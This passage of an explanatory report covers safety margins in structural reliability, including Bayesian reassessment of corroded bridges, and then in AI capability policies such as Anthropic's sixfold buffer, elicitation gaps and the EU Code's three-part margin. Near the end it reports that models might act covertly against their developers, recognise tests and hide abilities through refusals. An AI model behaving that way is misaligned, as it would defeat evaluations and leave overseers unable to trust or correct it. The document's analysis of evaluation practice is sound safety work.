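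The panel also objects to basing decisions on the median or on an upper bound. Both depend on how much of the uncertainty the modeller has labelled epistemic, while the average hardly does. In the connector example, an engineer who called all the uncertainty random would report 1 in 820 with no range.

Li and colleagues argue for separating random variation from missing knowledge because a single number doesn't show how much further testing could help. A 1 in 820 chance that comes mostly from natural variation calls for a stronger connector. If it comes mostly from having only three results, a few more tests may be cheaper. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics Based on Separation* makes a similar case for tall buildings that sway in the wind. It proposes telling designers how likely it is, given what they don't know, that the random part of the risk is above some level.

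The panel accepts one important exception to its rule, when new evidence might raise the estimated hazard during a structure's life. The owner may then have to strengthen the structure at great expense, while a lower estimate would save little. The initial design should therefore be more cautious, by an amount that depends on how much the estimate could change.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) treats the failure probability as uncertain and shows that its average is the combined value, so the combined number can always be calculated from the separate ones. For a single connector that someone must approve today, the average is enough. For a group of connectors, the engineer should combine the uncertainties only at the end. Combining them for each connector first and then multiplying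 gave a failure probability of 1.5 in a million for the connector with a spare, when the correct value was 14 in a million.

### What the number means

Even the combined probability is hard to interpret. JCSS's *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* discusses three readings.

In the first interpretation, the failure probability is a frequency. If N similar structures each have a yearly failure rate p, about pNT of them will fail in T years. At the Eurocode's one-year target of 1.3 in a million, 10,000 offices would have 0.65 failures on average in 50 years. JCSS rejects this interpretation for structural design because the data behind the calculation are too scarce.

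In the second, the number has no meaning outside the code. A code that assumed more scatter and accepted a higher failure probability would be just as good if it led to the same beams. This fits how the American researchers calibrated their factors in 1980, but it gives no reason to use the number in a cost calculation or to revise it when someone measures a real structure.

JCSS prefers the third reading, in which the probability is a degree of belief held by a group of experts. It should be right on average over many decisions, as long as the experts are not consistently too optimistic or pessimistic, which is hard to check. Beck, Gomes and Bazan (2012) point out in *On the Robustness of Structural Risk Optimization with Respect to Epistemic Uncertainties* that the expected costs used to find the cheapest design depend on these same beliefs.

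The choice of distribution can matter more than anything measured in the tests. Take the connector with a known mean of 60 kN and a standard deviation of 10, under a load of 25 kN:

| | Normal strength | Lognormal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent fractile | 43.6 kN | 45.1 kN |
| Failure probability | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 10 million |

The two distributions differ by only 3 percent at the characteristic strength, where test results are fairly common, but at 25 kN their failure probabilities differ by a factor of more than 2,000. JCSS notes that it would take an unrealistic amount of data to settle which distribution type is right, so it standardises the types instead. That makes calculated probabilities comparable, but it doesn't bring them closer to the real failure rate.

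### Failures that the calculation leaves out

The calculations also exclude gross human error, such as a missing bolt or a misread drawing. According to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, EN 1990 assumes qualified designers, skilled builders and adequate supervision. CEN warns that calculated failure probabilities are not directly related to observed failure rates, because human error strongly influences the observed rates. JCSS calls gross error one of the main reasons for the difference.

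The roof of the Hartford Civic Arena, for example, collapsed in 1978 under much less load than it should have been able to carry, because its compression bars had less bracing than the designers had assumed. A larger snow factor would have been an expensive and unreliable defence against that mistake.

Gross errors make real failures more common than calculated, but hidden strength, such as that of cladding, makes them less common. The Belarusian steel structures mentioned earlier had an acceptable record despite a calculated β of 2.3, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 100.

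The British death rate, which includes deaths caused by errors, is 0.14 per million people a year. Someone who was always inside a building that just met the Eurocode's one-year target, and who would die in any failure, would face a risk about nine times as high, 1.3 in a million a year. This comparison only weakly supports the calculated probabilities, because the target applies to a single member, a building has hundreds of members, and most member failures kill nobody.

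## Reassessing an existing bridge with new data

A designer has to allow for every batch of steel and concrete that a builder might deliver. Once the bridge is built, an engineer can test samples of the materials actually used. The bridge may also have corroded, and its traffic may have grown heavier. Engineers who reassess an old bridge therefore combine what the designers knew with what they find on site. They also have to decide how safe the bridge must be, given that strengthening it is difficult and expensive.

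### A corroded bridge in Portugal

*Bayesian assessment of an existing bridge* (Jacinto, Neves and Santos, 2015) describes a 1970s concrete road bridge near the mouth of the River Lis. It had four parallel beams over three spans, 60 metres in all. Sea air had corroded it so badly that by the summer of 2010 its owner had decided to replace it within a year, but still had to decide whether to close it in the meantime.

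The first check used the partial factors for new structures. It divided the steel strength given in the original drawings by the usual 1.15. At the middle of the central span, each beam had eleven main bars, six in the lower layer and five above. The check assumed that corrosion had removed half of the lower layer, or 27 percent of all the steel, and that each beam carried a full line of lorry wheels without sharing the load with neighbouring beams. On these assumptions, the outer beam was too weak in bending at mid-span, so the bridge failed the check.

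Next they gave each uncertain quantity a distribution and calculated the reliability index for one year. β was 3.04, a failure probability of about 1.2 in 1,000. The squared sensitivity factors showed where the uncertainty came from:

| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Steel lost to corrosion | 50% |
| Strength of the steel | 22% |
| Error in the structural analysis | 11% |
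| Error in the bending formula | 11% |
| Weight of the bridge and its surfacing | 4% |
| Traffic | 2% |
| Position of the bars | 1% |
| Strength of the concrete | under 0.1% |

They had already drilled nine concrete cores, but a beam like this bends until its steel yields, so the concrete hardly mattered and more cores would have wasted money. Knowing the steel loss exactly would have raised β to roughly 4.2 if the average loss had stayed the same.

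They therefore measured some bars near one end, because the middle of the central span was hard to reach and cutting into it would have damaged the weakest part of the bridge. All the bars had started at 25 mm. One behind sound concrete still measured 25 mm, and so did an exposed bar once they had brushed off the rust. Two badly corroded bars measured 17 and 18 mm. Because a bar's cross-sectional area is proportional to the square of its diameter, these two had 46 and 52 percent of their steel left. The four bars averaged about 74 percent, compared with the 50 percent first assumed. With these measurements, β rose to 3.9, a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000, and the bridge stayed open until its replacement.

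The decision depended on the choice of target as well as on the four bars. The Eurocode's target β of 3.8 is for 50 years and is equivalent to 4.7 for one year. Jacinto and colleagues took "50 years" to mean a structure's whole life, however long, and applied 3.8 to the one year that remained. Against 4.7, the bridge would have failed the assessment again. Their reading is defensible if the bridge closes after a year, but it would be unsafe to repeat. Ten such extensions at the same yearly risk would bring the total failure probability to nearly 5 in 10,000, a β of 3.3.

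### Four cores and a prior estimate

The increase in β from 3.04 to 3.9 came from Bayesian updating. The engineer starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about a quantity before the test. The engineer multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the observed results if that value were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution after the test.

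For the corroded bars this took a computer simulation, but with normal distributions the sum is short. Suppose that old drawings and similar bridges suggest an average concrete strength of 40 MPa, with a standard deviation of 6 to express doubt about that average. Four cores from the bridge average 34 MPa, and individual cores scatter with a standard deviation of 4. Each source of information gets a weight equal to one over its variance:

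1. The prior has a weight of 1/6² = 0.028.
2. The average of four cores has a variance of 4²/4, so its weight is 4/4² = 0.25.
3. The posterior mean is the weighted average, (0.028 × 40 + 0.25 × 34)/0.278 = 34.6 MPa.
4. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√0.278 = 1.9 MPa.

The cores get 90 percent of the weight, so the estimate moves most of the way from 40 to 34.

The 1.9 MPa is the uncertainty in the average strength. Strength at any one place also varies around that average with a standard deviation of 4 MPa, so the total uncertainty for a single place is √(1.9² + 4²), or 4.4 MPa. Sixteen cores with the same average would reduce the uncertainty in the average from 1.9 to 1.0 MPa, but the total would fall only to 4.1 MPa. Builders pour a bridge in many batches and compact some parts better than others, and each core shows only the strength of its own concrete, so an engineer would have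 to test all the concrete to remove the remaining uncertainty. Some of the 4 MPa may be test error, which doesn't affect the bridge's strength. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 MPa, the standard deviation of the actual strength is 3.5 MPa.

Before the tests, the engineer estimated that 5 percent of places would have a strength below 28.1 MPa. After the tests, that threshold is 27.3 MPa. The estimated average strength fell by more than 5 MPa, but the engineer is now much surer of it, which almost offsets the effect of the lower average on the threshold.

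Concrete strength varied widely among the nine cores from the River Lis bridge, although the design specified the same concrete throughout. Cores from the end supports had strengths of 63.5 to 68.5 MPa, those from the piers 34.5 to 60.5 MPa, and those from the deck 41 to 45 MPa. Jacinto and colleagues calculated a characteristic strength of 36.6 MPa from the three deck cores and 29.7 MPa from all nine, and used the lower value.

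The variation in steel strength has a similar structure. In the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's model, the standard deviation of 30 MPa combines 19 MPa for differences between mills, 22 MPa for differences between batches from one mill, and 8 MPa for differences within a batch. Several samples from one bar therefore provide very little information about bars from other batches or mills.

Lang (2025), in *EN 1990-2 Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design*, describes a 1940s factory that was to become a cultural centre. A concrete floor beam needed a bending strength of 223 kilonewton-metres (kNm). Its calculated strength was only 152 kNm, using the usual factor of 1.15 and a characteristic steel strength of 180 MPa based on prior information. To limit damage, the owner allowed only one bar to be sampled. Four specimens from that bar yielded at an average of 307 MPa, all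 within 11 MPa of each other, with a coefficient of variation (V) of 0.01.

Using that scatter directly would have given the beam a strength of about 289 kNm. The assessment instead used a V of 0.08, a characteristic strength of 260 MPa and a partial factor of 1.08. This gave the beam a strength of 233 kNm, and it passed by less than 5 percent. Nearly all the gain came from the higher characteristic strength, so the result depends heavily on one bar being typical of the building.

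### Years of survival and load tests

Some evidence concerns the whole structure instead of one material. If F is failure and I is an observation, the updated failure probability is

P(F given I) = P(F and I) / P(I)

For example, a bridge might have carried a certain load without damage. Frangopol, Yang and colleagues explain in *Reliability-based analysis and life-cycle management of load tests* that its strength must then be at least as great as the effect of that load. The engineer can discard all lower strengths and recalculate.

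The member from the first section has a mean strength of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and its variable load has a mean of 25 with a standard deviation of 6.25. Its β is 3.12. The table shows how β changes if the member is known to have carried a particular load, and how likely it was to break under that load.

| Load carried | Chance of breaking under it | Failure probability afterwards | β afterwards |
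|---|---|---|---|
| none known | – | 8.9 in 10,000 | 3.12 |
| 30 | 3 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 10,000 | 3.13 |
| 35 | 1 in 740 | 7.7 in 10,000 | 3.17 |
| 40 | 1 in 44 | 4.0 in 10,000 | 3.35 |
| 45 | 1 in 6 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 3.76 |

Surviving a load of 30 barely raises a member's calculated reliability, because failure at that load was already thought very unlikely. Similarly, a long record of ordinary traffic shows little more than that the bridge can carry ordinary traffic. An observation is informative only if a weak bridge would probably have failed, so a useful proof load test requires a heavy load. Frangopol and colleagues set it at the level of the factored live load. A load that heavy also makes the test dangerous, so crews need to watch for cracks and stop early.

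Survival is better evidence against gross errors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the builders omitted some reinforcing bars, and that without them the bridge would fail under a lorry so heavy that one crosses only every 100 years on average. After 20 years without failure, the chance that the bars are missing has fallen only to 8.3 percent. If such a lorry crosses every five years on average, that chance has fallen to about 0.1 percent.

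In either case, the record shows only how strong the bridge was at the time. A lorry's safe crossing in 1995 is weak evidence that the bridge is safe now if the bars have since lost a third of their steel.

CEN's 2024 draft of the new Eurocode part allows engineers to rely on a structure's past performance in some cases. A careful inspection must reveal no significant damage, the engineer must understand how the structure could fail, and the structure must have performed well for long enough to have experienced extreme loads. Countries can restrict this method or add conditions.

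### Measured traffic and strain

Engineers can also measure the loads on a bridge. For the River Lis bridge, Jacinto and colleagues instead derived the traffic loads from the Portuguese code, which puts 50 kN on each wheel of its standard lorry. In their model, the heaviest wheel load in 50 years averages 46 kN, and the heaviest in a single year averages 39 kN. The bridge's short remaining life therefore reduced the traffic load by 15 percent without any traffic measurements.

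A traffic survey could have been useful even though traffic accounted for only 2 percent of the variance, because traffic caused about 35 percent of the average bending moment. If a survey had found the heaviest lorries to be 20 percent heavier than assumed, the total moment would have risen by 7 percent, and β would have fallen noticeably. Sensitivity factors reflect each variable's share of the variance and do not show whether its assumed average is correct.

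Strain gauges help with a different uncertainty, the error in the structural analysis. An engineer parks a lorry of known weight on the bridge and compares the measured stretching of the beams with the prediction. Jacinto and colleagues had no such measurement and assumed a V of 0.05 for this error. They considered the Joint Committee's recommended value of 0.10 excessive for an existing bridge. Using 0.10 would have lowered the first β from about 3.0 to roughly 2.6, which is about half the effect of the four measured bars.

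Low strains do not prove high strength, however. CEN warns that a structure can behave differently close to failure than under a test load, and that neighbouring parts may share the load. A stiff parapet or a rusted bearing might reduce the strain under a 30-tonne lorry, then crack or slip under a much heavier one. If measurements differ greatly from the prediction, CEN asks the engineer to find out why, even when the difference looks favourable.

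### Lower targets and the risk to life

Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder (2010) argue in *Safety philosophy for existing structures and partial factors for traffic loads* that requiring every old bridge to meet the standard for new ones would be uneconomical. Specifying thicker reinforcing bars during design costs little, but strengthening a bridge later requires scaffolding, traffic diversions and new steel fixed to old concrete. The benefit also lasts for fewer years.

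For the new $10 million office, the simple cost formula gave an optimal yearly failure probability of 1.4 in 100,000, which corresponds to a β of 4.2. If strengthening costs ten times as much and only 10 years remain instead of 50, the optimal probability is 50 times as high, or 7 in 10,000, and β falls to 3.2.

An old bridge's short remaining life doesn't reduce the yearly risk to the people who cross it, so codes and guides limit how far economics can lower the reliability target. The main guide here is the international concrete federation's fib Bulletin 80, *Partial factor methods for existing concrete structures* (2016). Gino, Castaldo and colleagues (2020), in *Partial factor methods for existing structures according to fib Bulletin 80*, explain that the bulletin sets one economic target for deciding whether a structure needs work and another that it must meet after an upgrade. The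 bulletin also limits the risk to individuals and to groups, and the strictest requirement governs.

Gino and colleagues applied the bulletin to a prestressed concrete bridge at Avigliana, near Turin, that opened in 1990. They assumed that all 120 metres might collapse together. At the bulletin's estimate of 0.09 deaths per metre of collapse, that would kill about 11 people. The target came to 3.73 if the bridge had 22 years left and 3.42 if it had 72. The target is lower for the longer life because both values correspond to the same yearly failure probability of about 4 in a million.

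That limit is more than three times the Eurocode's one-year target for new offices, but about a tenth of the risk at the River Lis. The comparison is rough, because the collapse of one 23-metre span there would have endangered fewer people. Even so, an engineer who converts a lifetime target to a single year should check the yearly risk to life separately.

The figure of 0.09 deaths per metre rests on ten bridge collapses, and Gino and colleagues call the resulting criterion extremely approximate. In *A practical framework for determining target reliability indices*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used data on 241 collapses of small and medium bridges in China between 1983 and 2024. They first define the decision and model the structure, then use the collapse record to estimate how many people die when a bridge fails. From this they derive limits on individual and group risk, a cost optimum,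 and a limit based on the cost of saving one more life. They recommend three levels of target reliability, for whole bridges and for single components.

Collapse records are good evidence of how deadly a failure is, but weaker evidence of how often bridges fail, because estimating that rate also requires knowing how many similar bridges stayed up.

*Target reliability of new and existing structures* (Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder) proposes stating every target as a yearly failure rate to avoid the confusion over periods. *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023) covers yearly requirements for bridges that may be deteriorating. A yearly target suits such bridges better because their failure probability rises with time, and a lifetime figure could hide a high risk of failure in the final year.

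### Recalculating the partial factors

Most assessments still use partial factors, because few engineers have time for a full probabilistic analysis of every bridge. *Calibration of partial safety factors using FORM* (Jacinto, Santos and Neves, 2020) shows that a variable's partial factor depends on its distribution type, its coefficient of variation V, the fractile used for its characteristic value, its sensitivity factor, and the target reliability index β. For an existing bridge, measurements can change V, and the owner or the code can change the target β.

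Bulletin 80 offers two ways to do this. In the design value method, the engineer works out each factor afresh from the updated distribution. In the adjusted partial factor method, the engineer multiplies the factor for new structures by a correction, ω. For a lognormal strength with a 5 percent fractile and the usual sensitivity factor of 0.8, the correction is approximately

ω = exp[(0.8β − 1.645)V] / exp[(0.8 × 3.8 − 1.645)V₀]

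where V₀ is the scatter assumed for new structures. With Avigliana's lower target of 3.42 and a V₀ of 0.15, the usual concrete factor of 1.5 changes as follows:

| V of concrete strength after testing | ω | Partial factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 1.43 |
| 0.225 | 1.04 | 1.56 |

If the tests show more scatter than expected, the factor is higher than the one for new structures, despite the lower target. Gino and colleagues tried this range of scatter at Avigliana because they had no test results. The bridge passed with every set of factors, including the ordinary ones for new bridges, and most of the load factors differed by only 1 to 5 percent. The case shows how the methods work, but it is not evidence that they prevent needless strengthening.

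Official standards have followed slowly. Feiri and colleagues note that the international standard ISO 13822 of 2010 and a European technical specification of 2020 both contain guidance on adjusting factors after an inspection and material tests. The full Eurocode part, EN 1990-2, took about 20 years. A list from LNEC, Portugal's national civil engineering laboratory, gives the publication date of EN 1990-2 as 18 March 2026. The German standards institute opened a consultation on a first amendment that August (DIN, 2026).

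CEN's draft of this part makes the partial factor method the normal method but also allows reliability-based and risk-informed ones. Engineers work in stages, from a quick check to a detailed one. Each country can set its own reliability levels. Load factors stay fixed unless a country permits adjustments. The code for each material can set conditions for adjusting strength factors, as the annex to the 2023 concrete code does. The draft also states that a structure that does not meet current design standards is not necessarily unsafe.

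IABSE, the international association for bridge engineers, doubts that partial factors can make proper use of measurements and inspections. The River Lis case supports that view, because the crucial measurement was how much steel was left, and no standard partial factor covers corrosion of that kind.

### Selective samples and hidden damage

All these calculations assume the samples are typical of the bridge, but engineers usually take them where access is easy and damage does little harm. If the four cores in the earlier example came from places that were on average 3 MPa stronger than the rest, the estimate would be 2.7 MPa too high. With 16 cores from the same places, it would be 2.9 MPa too high, and the engineer would be more confident in it. CEN's draft calls for enough samples from representative locations to be statistically useful. The owner of the factory building did not allow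 this.

The four bars sampled from the River Lis bridge came from outside the critical section, and the engineers chose them to show different conditions rather than at random. The sample could therefore have been in better or worse condition than the bars at the critical section. Most of the concrete cover there was still in place, so those bars may well have been in better condition than the sample, in which two of the four were badly corroded, but nobody opened the concrete to check.

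Hidden deterioration is more dangerous, because an inspector may see no sign of it. In many prestressed bridges, the steel cables run through ducts filled with grout. Where the grout has gaps, the cables can corrode unseen and the bridge can collapse with little warning. *SAFOTEB project* (2023) found no European code with specific guidance on assessing such bridges. Spot checks can easily miss local damage. If 5 percent of a cable's length is badly corroded, inspectors who open the duct at ten random points have a 60 percent chance of missing all of it.

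The Avigliana bridge has cables of this type. Gino and colleagues judged it free of corrosion after visual and external inspections, which could not rule out gaps inside the ducts. The judgment matters because Bulletin 80 assumes a constant annual failure probability, so its methods do not directly apply to a bridge that is actively corroding.

### Updating in one direction

Owners save a lot of money when a bridge passes, which affects which evidence engineers look for. At the River Lis and in the factory, engineers gathered more data because the structure had failed a check, and they stopped once it passed. IStructE's *Appraising factors of safety in existing engineered structures*, a British guide, describes a similar sequence in which engineers refine the calculations, reduce the partial factors to reflect greater certainty, and then consider how serious any remaining overload is.

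Suppose a bridge has a true β of 3.5 and needs 3.8, and each assessment has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single assessment would wrongly pass it 23 percent of the time. If the engineer may redo a failed assessment up to twice and keep only the last result, the bridge passes 54 percent of the time. If the engineer always makes three assessments and averages them, it passes about 10 percent of the time.

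Bayesian updating avoids much of this problem if the engineer starts from a fair prior and keeps every result. The River Lis calculation included the two corroded bars as well as the two sound ones. Favourable updates should also be common, because first checks deliberately use cautious assumptions, such as the loss of half the lower bars. The method does not protect against an engineer who replaces one assumption after another until the bridge passes, or who measures only the quantities likely to improve the result.

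It also doesn't help with bridges that pass the first check, because nobody takes samples from them. Some will have weaker concrete or less steel than their drawings show. A road authority could estimate how many by testing a few of these bridges at random each year. It could also agree in advance to lower their ratings if the results were bad.

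## Safety buffers in AI capability policies

Developers have to test an AI model after training to find out what it can do, because no design specifies its abilities in advance. Some of those abilities may be dangerous, so several developers have written policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Like structural codes, these policies need a margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and further training may soon make it more capable.

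### Thresholds, elicitation and effective compute

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks that test whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computers. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model. The threshold is a little like a limit state, with the model's ability in place of the load effect, although exceeding it need not cause harm if the safeguards are ready. The capability buffer is the distance between the measured ability and the threshold.

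Test results depend partly on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, a process developers call elicitation. Testers can improve the instructions, give the model software tools, or train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). They also need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got the model to do and what someone could make it do. This gap mostly leads tests to underestimate a model's abilities, though a model that has memorised the answers can score too high.

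Buffers are usually measured in effective compute, which is compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) adjusted for how efficiently the training methods turn calculation into ability. For example, a model trained with twice the compute, using methods that are twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The clearest example of a single factor is in the first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) of the AI developer Anthropic. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning and the level of concern.

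Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then give a warning at 100. In the worst case, the tests give no warning at 99 units, and the next test comes at 396. Effective compute can still grow by about half before it reaches 600. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue during the tests.

The sixfold figure therefore had two stated parts, a factor of 4 for the gap between tests and a factor of 1.5 for the time they take. Anthropic also meant the buffer to help with the problem that a model tested halfway through training may do worse than it will after fine-tuning, and to avoid, in most cases, having to withdraw a released model whose abilities the testers had underestimated. Neither problem had its own share of the six, much as the old factor of safety on stress covered several uncertainties with a single number.

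### One success in ten tries

Anthropic applied the buffer by setting a pass mark. For autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, it listed five example tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. These included writing a simple computer worm and adding a feature to open-source software. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected someone could easily improve on a 10 percent success rate. The model reached the evaluation threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic called this a conservative choice that implemented the safety buffer.

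The rule is cautious, but chance still affects the result. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of passing a task in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If all five tasks were like this, the model would pass three or more of them 77 percent of the time. In almost a quarter of cases, it would not trigger the warning.

A more serious weakness is that nothing connected passing half the tasks to a factor of six in effective compute. Anthropic could have tested models of different sizes and measured how the number of tasks passed rose with effective compute. It would also have needed to know how many tasks a dangerous model would pass. The policy's main text defined the dangerous level of autonomy as a 50 percent success rate on these same tasks, so it is hard to see how the warning threshold differed from the dangerous level.

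The policy left much else to judgment. Anthropic had not yet published any tasks or pass marks for biological and other weapons. If a model triggered a warning before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it concluded that the real buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training.

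### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. Its latest evaluations were three days late, and some had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because model abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

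Version 2 of the policy, published the same month, removed the sixfold figure. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025, version 2.2) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. Version 2 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

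The longer interval would have used up more of the old sixfold buffer. In the same document, Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run had been equivalent to about a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, they amount to a factor of 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. With a fourfold increase from training, the total factor is 5.3 under the old schedule, just inside the buffer, and 6.9 under the new one, which exceeds it.

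In place of the number, Anthropic had to argue that a model was "sufficiently" far below each threshold. The argument had to cover how people might misuse the model, the test results, the quality of the elicitation, and informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. Testers also had to leave headroom in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it in the following months, although Anthropic admitted this was very hard to estimate. If the company could not make its case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

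That last rule is protective because doubt leads to stronger safeguards. It was tested in February 2026, when Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached one of the thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic noted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

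Anthropic had a fair reason to drop a figure it couldn't measure, but the figure had been useful. Without it, the company could not have reported that one set of evaluations fell short. Under version 2, an outsider could not tell whether "sufficiently far" meant a factor of two or ten.

### Arguments and risk reports

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still listed as the latest version on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no numerical buffer and no longer includes the fourfold testing interval. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks. These reports describe the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

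The policy also recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it can't commit to all of these recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful competitors. But it promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead.

The remaining numbers define thresholds, not distances from them. For instance, models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective compute used to grow ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the rate, because two years of growth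 would happen in one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limitations of its argument about misaligned models, which might act against their developers' intentions. Models might be better at acting covertly and might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities might change suddenly with scale. A buffer would have to cover similar uncertainties.

A dispute that autumn showed how hard the new threshold is to apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no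 part in its investigation, went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

Days later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

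The threshold's use of the word "expects" partly serves as a buffer, because a forecast can trigger stronger safeguards early. METR also calls this an early warning threshold, so crossing it does not mean that disaster is close. But the policy gives no estimate of how far the threshold lies below real danger. If the margin were known to be sixfold, a twofold disagreement about a model's ability would matter much less.

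### The three-part margin in the EU Code

European regulators have come closer to a set of partial factors. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act as the first legal framework on AI. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to meet the Act's requirements. Under Measure 4.1 of its chapter on safety and security, developers of the most advanced models must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and must allow for uncertainty about three things:

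- the source of the risk, for example because the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because testers may have under-elicited the model, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, because someone may get around them or switch them off

The first two parts largely overlap with Anthropic's old buffer. The third differs because it concerns how well the safeguards work rather than how capable the model is.

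The Code lists the parts of the margin but gives no sizes for them. A similar version of EN 1990 would require designers to allow for heavy loads, weak materials and errors in formulas, but leave every partial factor blank. The Code also sets no target reliability from which a developer could calculate the sizes, and no rule for combining the parts. Two developers could therefore allow factors of two and ten for later improvement, and both could call their margins appropriate.

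The Code is voluntary, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that it also informs how the Commission assesses developers that have not signed it and comply in some other way. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety work lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

The Act itself is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market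 access* (Stan, 2026). These fines are for breaches of the Act, so a thin margin would matter mainly as evidence that a developer had not properly assessed or reduced a risk.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcement quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission ever rejected a developer's margin as too small, that decision would begin to supply the missing numbers.

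### Other developers' margins

Other developers have also tended to be more precise about how often they test than about how much margin they leave. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead sets "indicator" scores on automated tests. A model that reaches one may have crossed a threshold, so experts then examine it more closely.

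In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Sixfold was therefore the interval between tests, whereas Anthropic used the same figure for its buffer. With a sixfold interval, the buffer would have to be more than sixfold to leave any time for testing. Google DeepMind promised an adequate buffer but did not give its size. In the February 2025 version, it said it might test more often or lower the score that triggers an alert if progress became too fast for the buffer.

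In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing autonomy. METR asked testers to separate real failures from spurious ones, such as those caused by a faulty tool that someone could easily fix, and to leave a margin for improvements made after the test. This approach treats elicitation as a separate source of error, which Anthropic's single factor did not.

| Policy | When to test | Margin |
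|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x in effective compute |
| OpenAI, 2023 | every 2x in effective compute | no figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | every 6x in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "adequate", no figure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | every 4x in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | "sufficiently" far below, no figure |
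| EU Code, 2025 | at points the developer chooses | three parts, no figures |
| Anthropic, 2026 | risk report every three to six months | no figure |

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and one of the most common gaps was that companies did not give a numerical risk tolerance. Without one, a company cannot show that its margin is large enough, just as a code committee cannot calibrate a partial factor without a target reliability.

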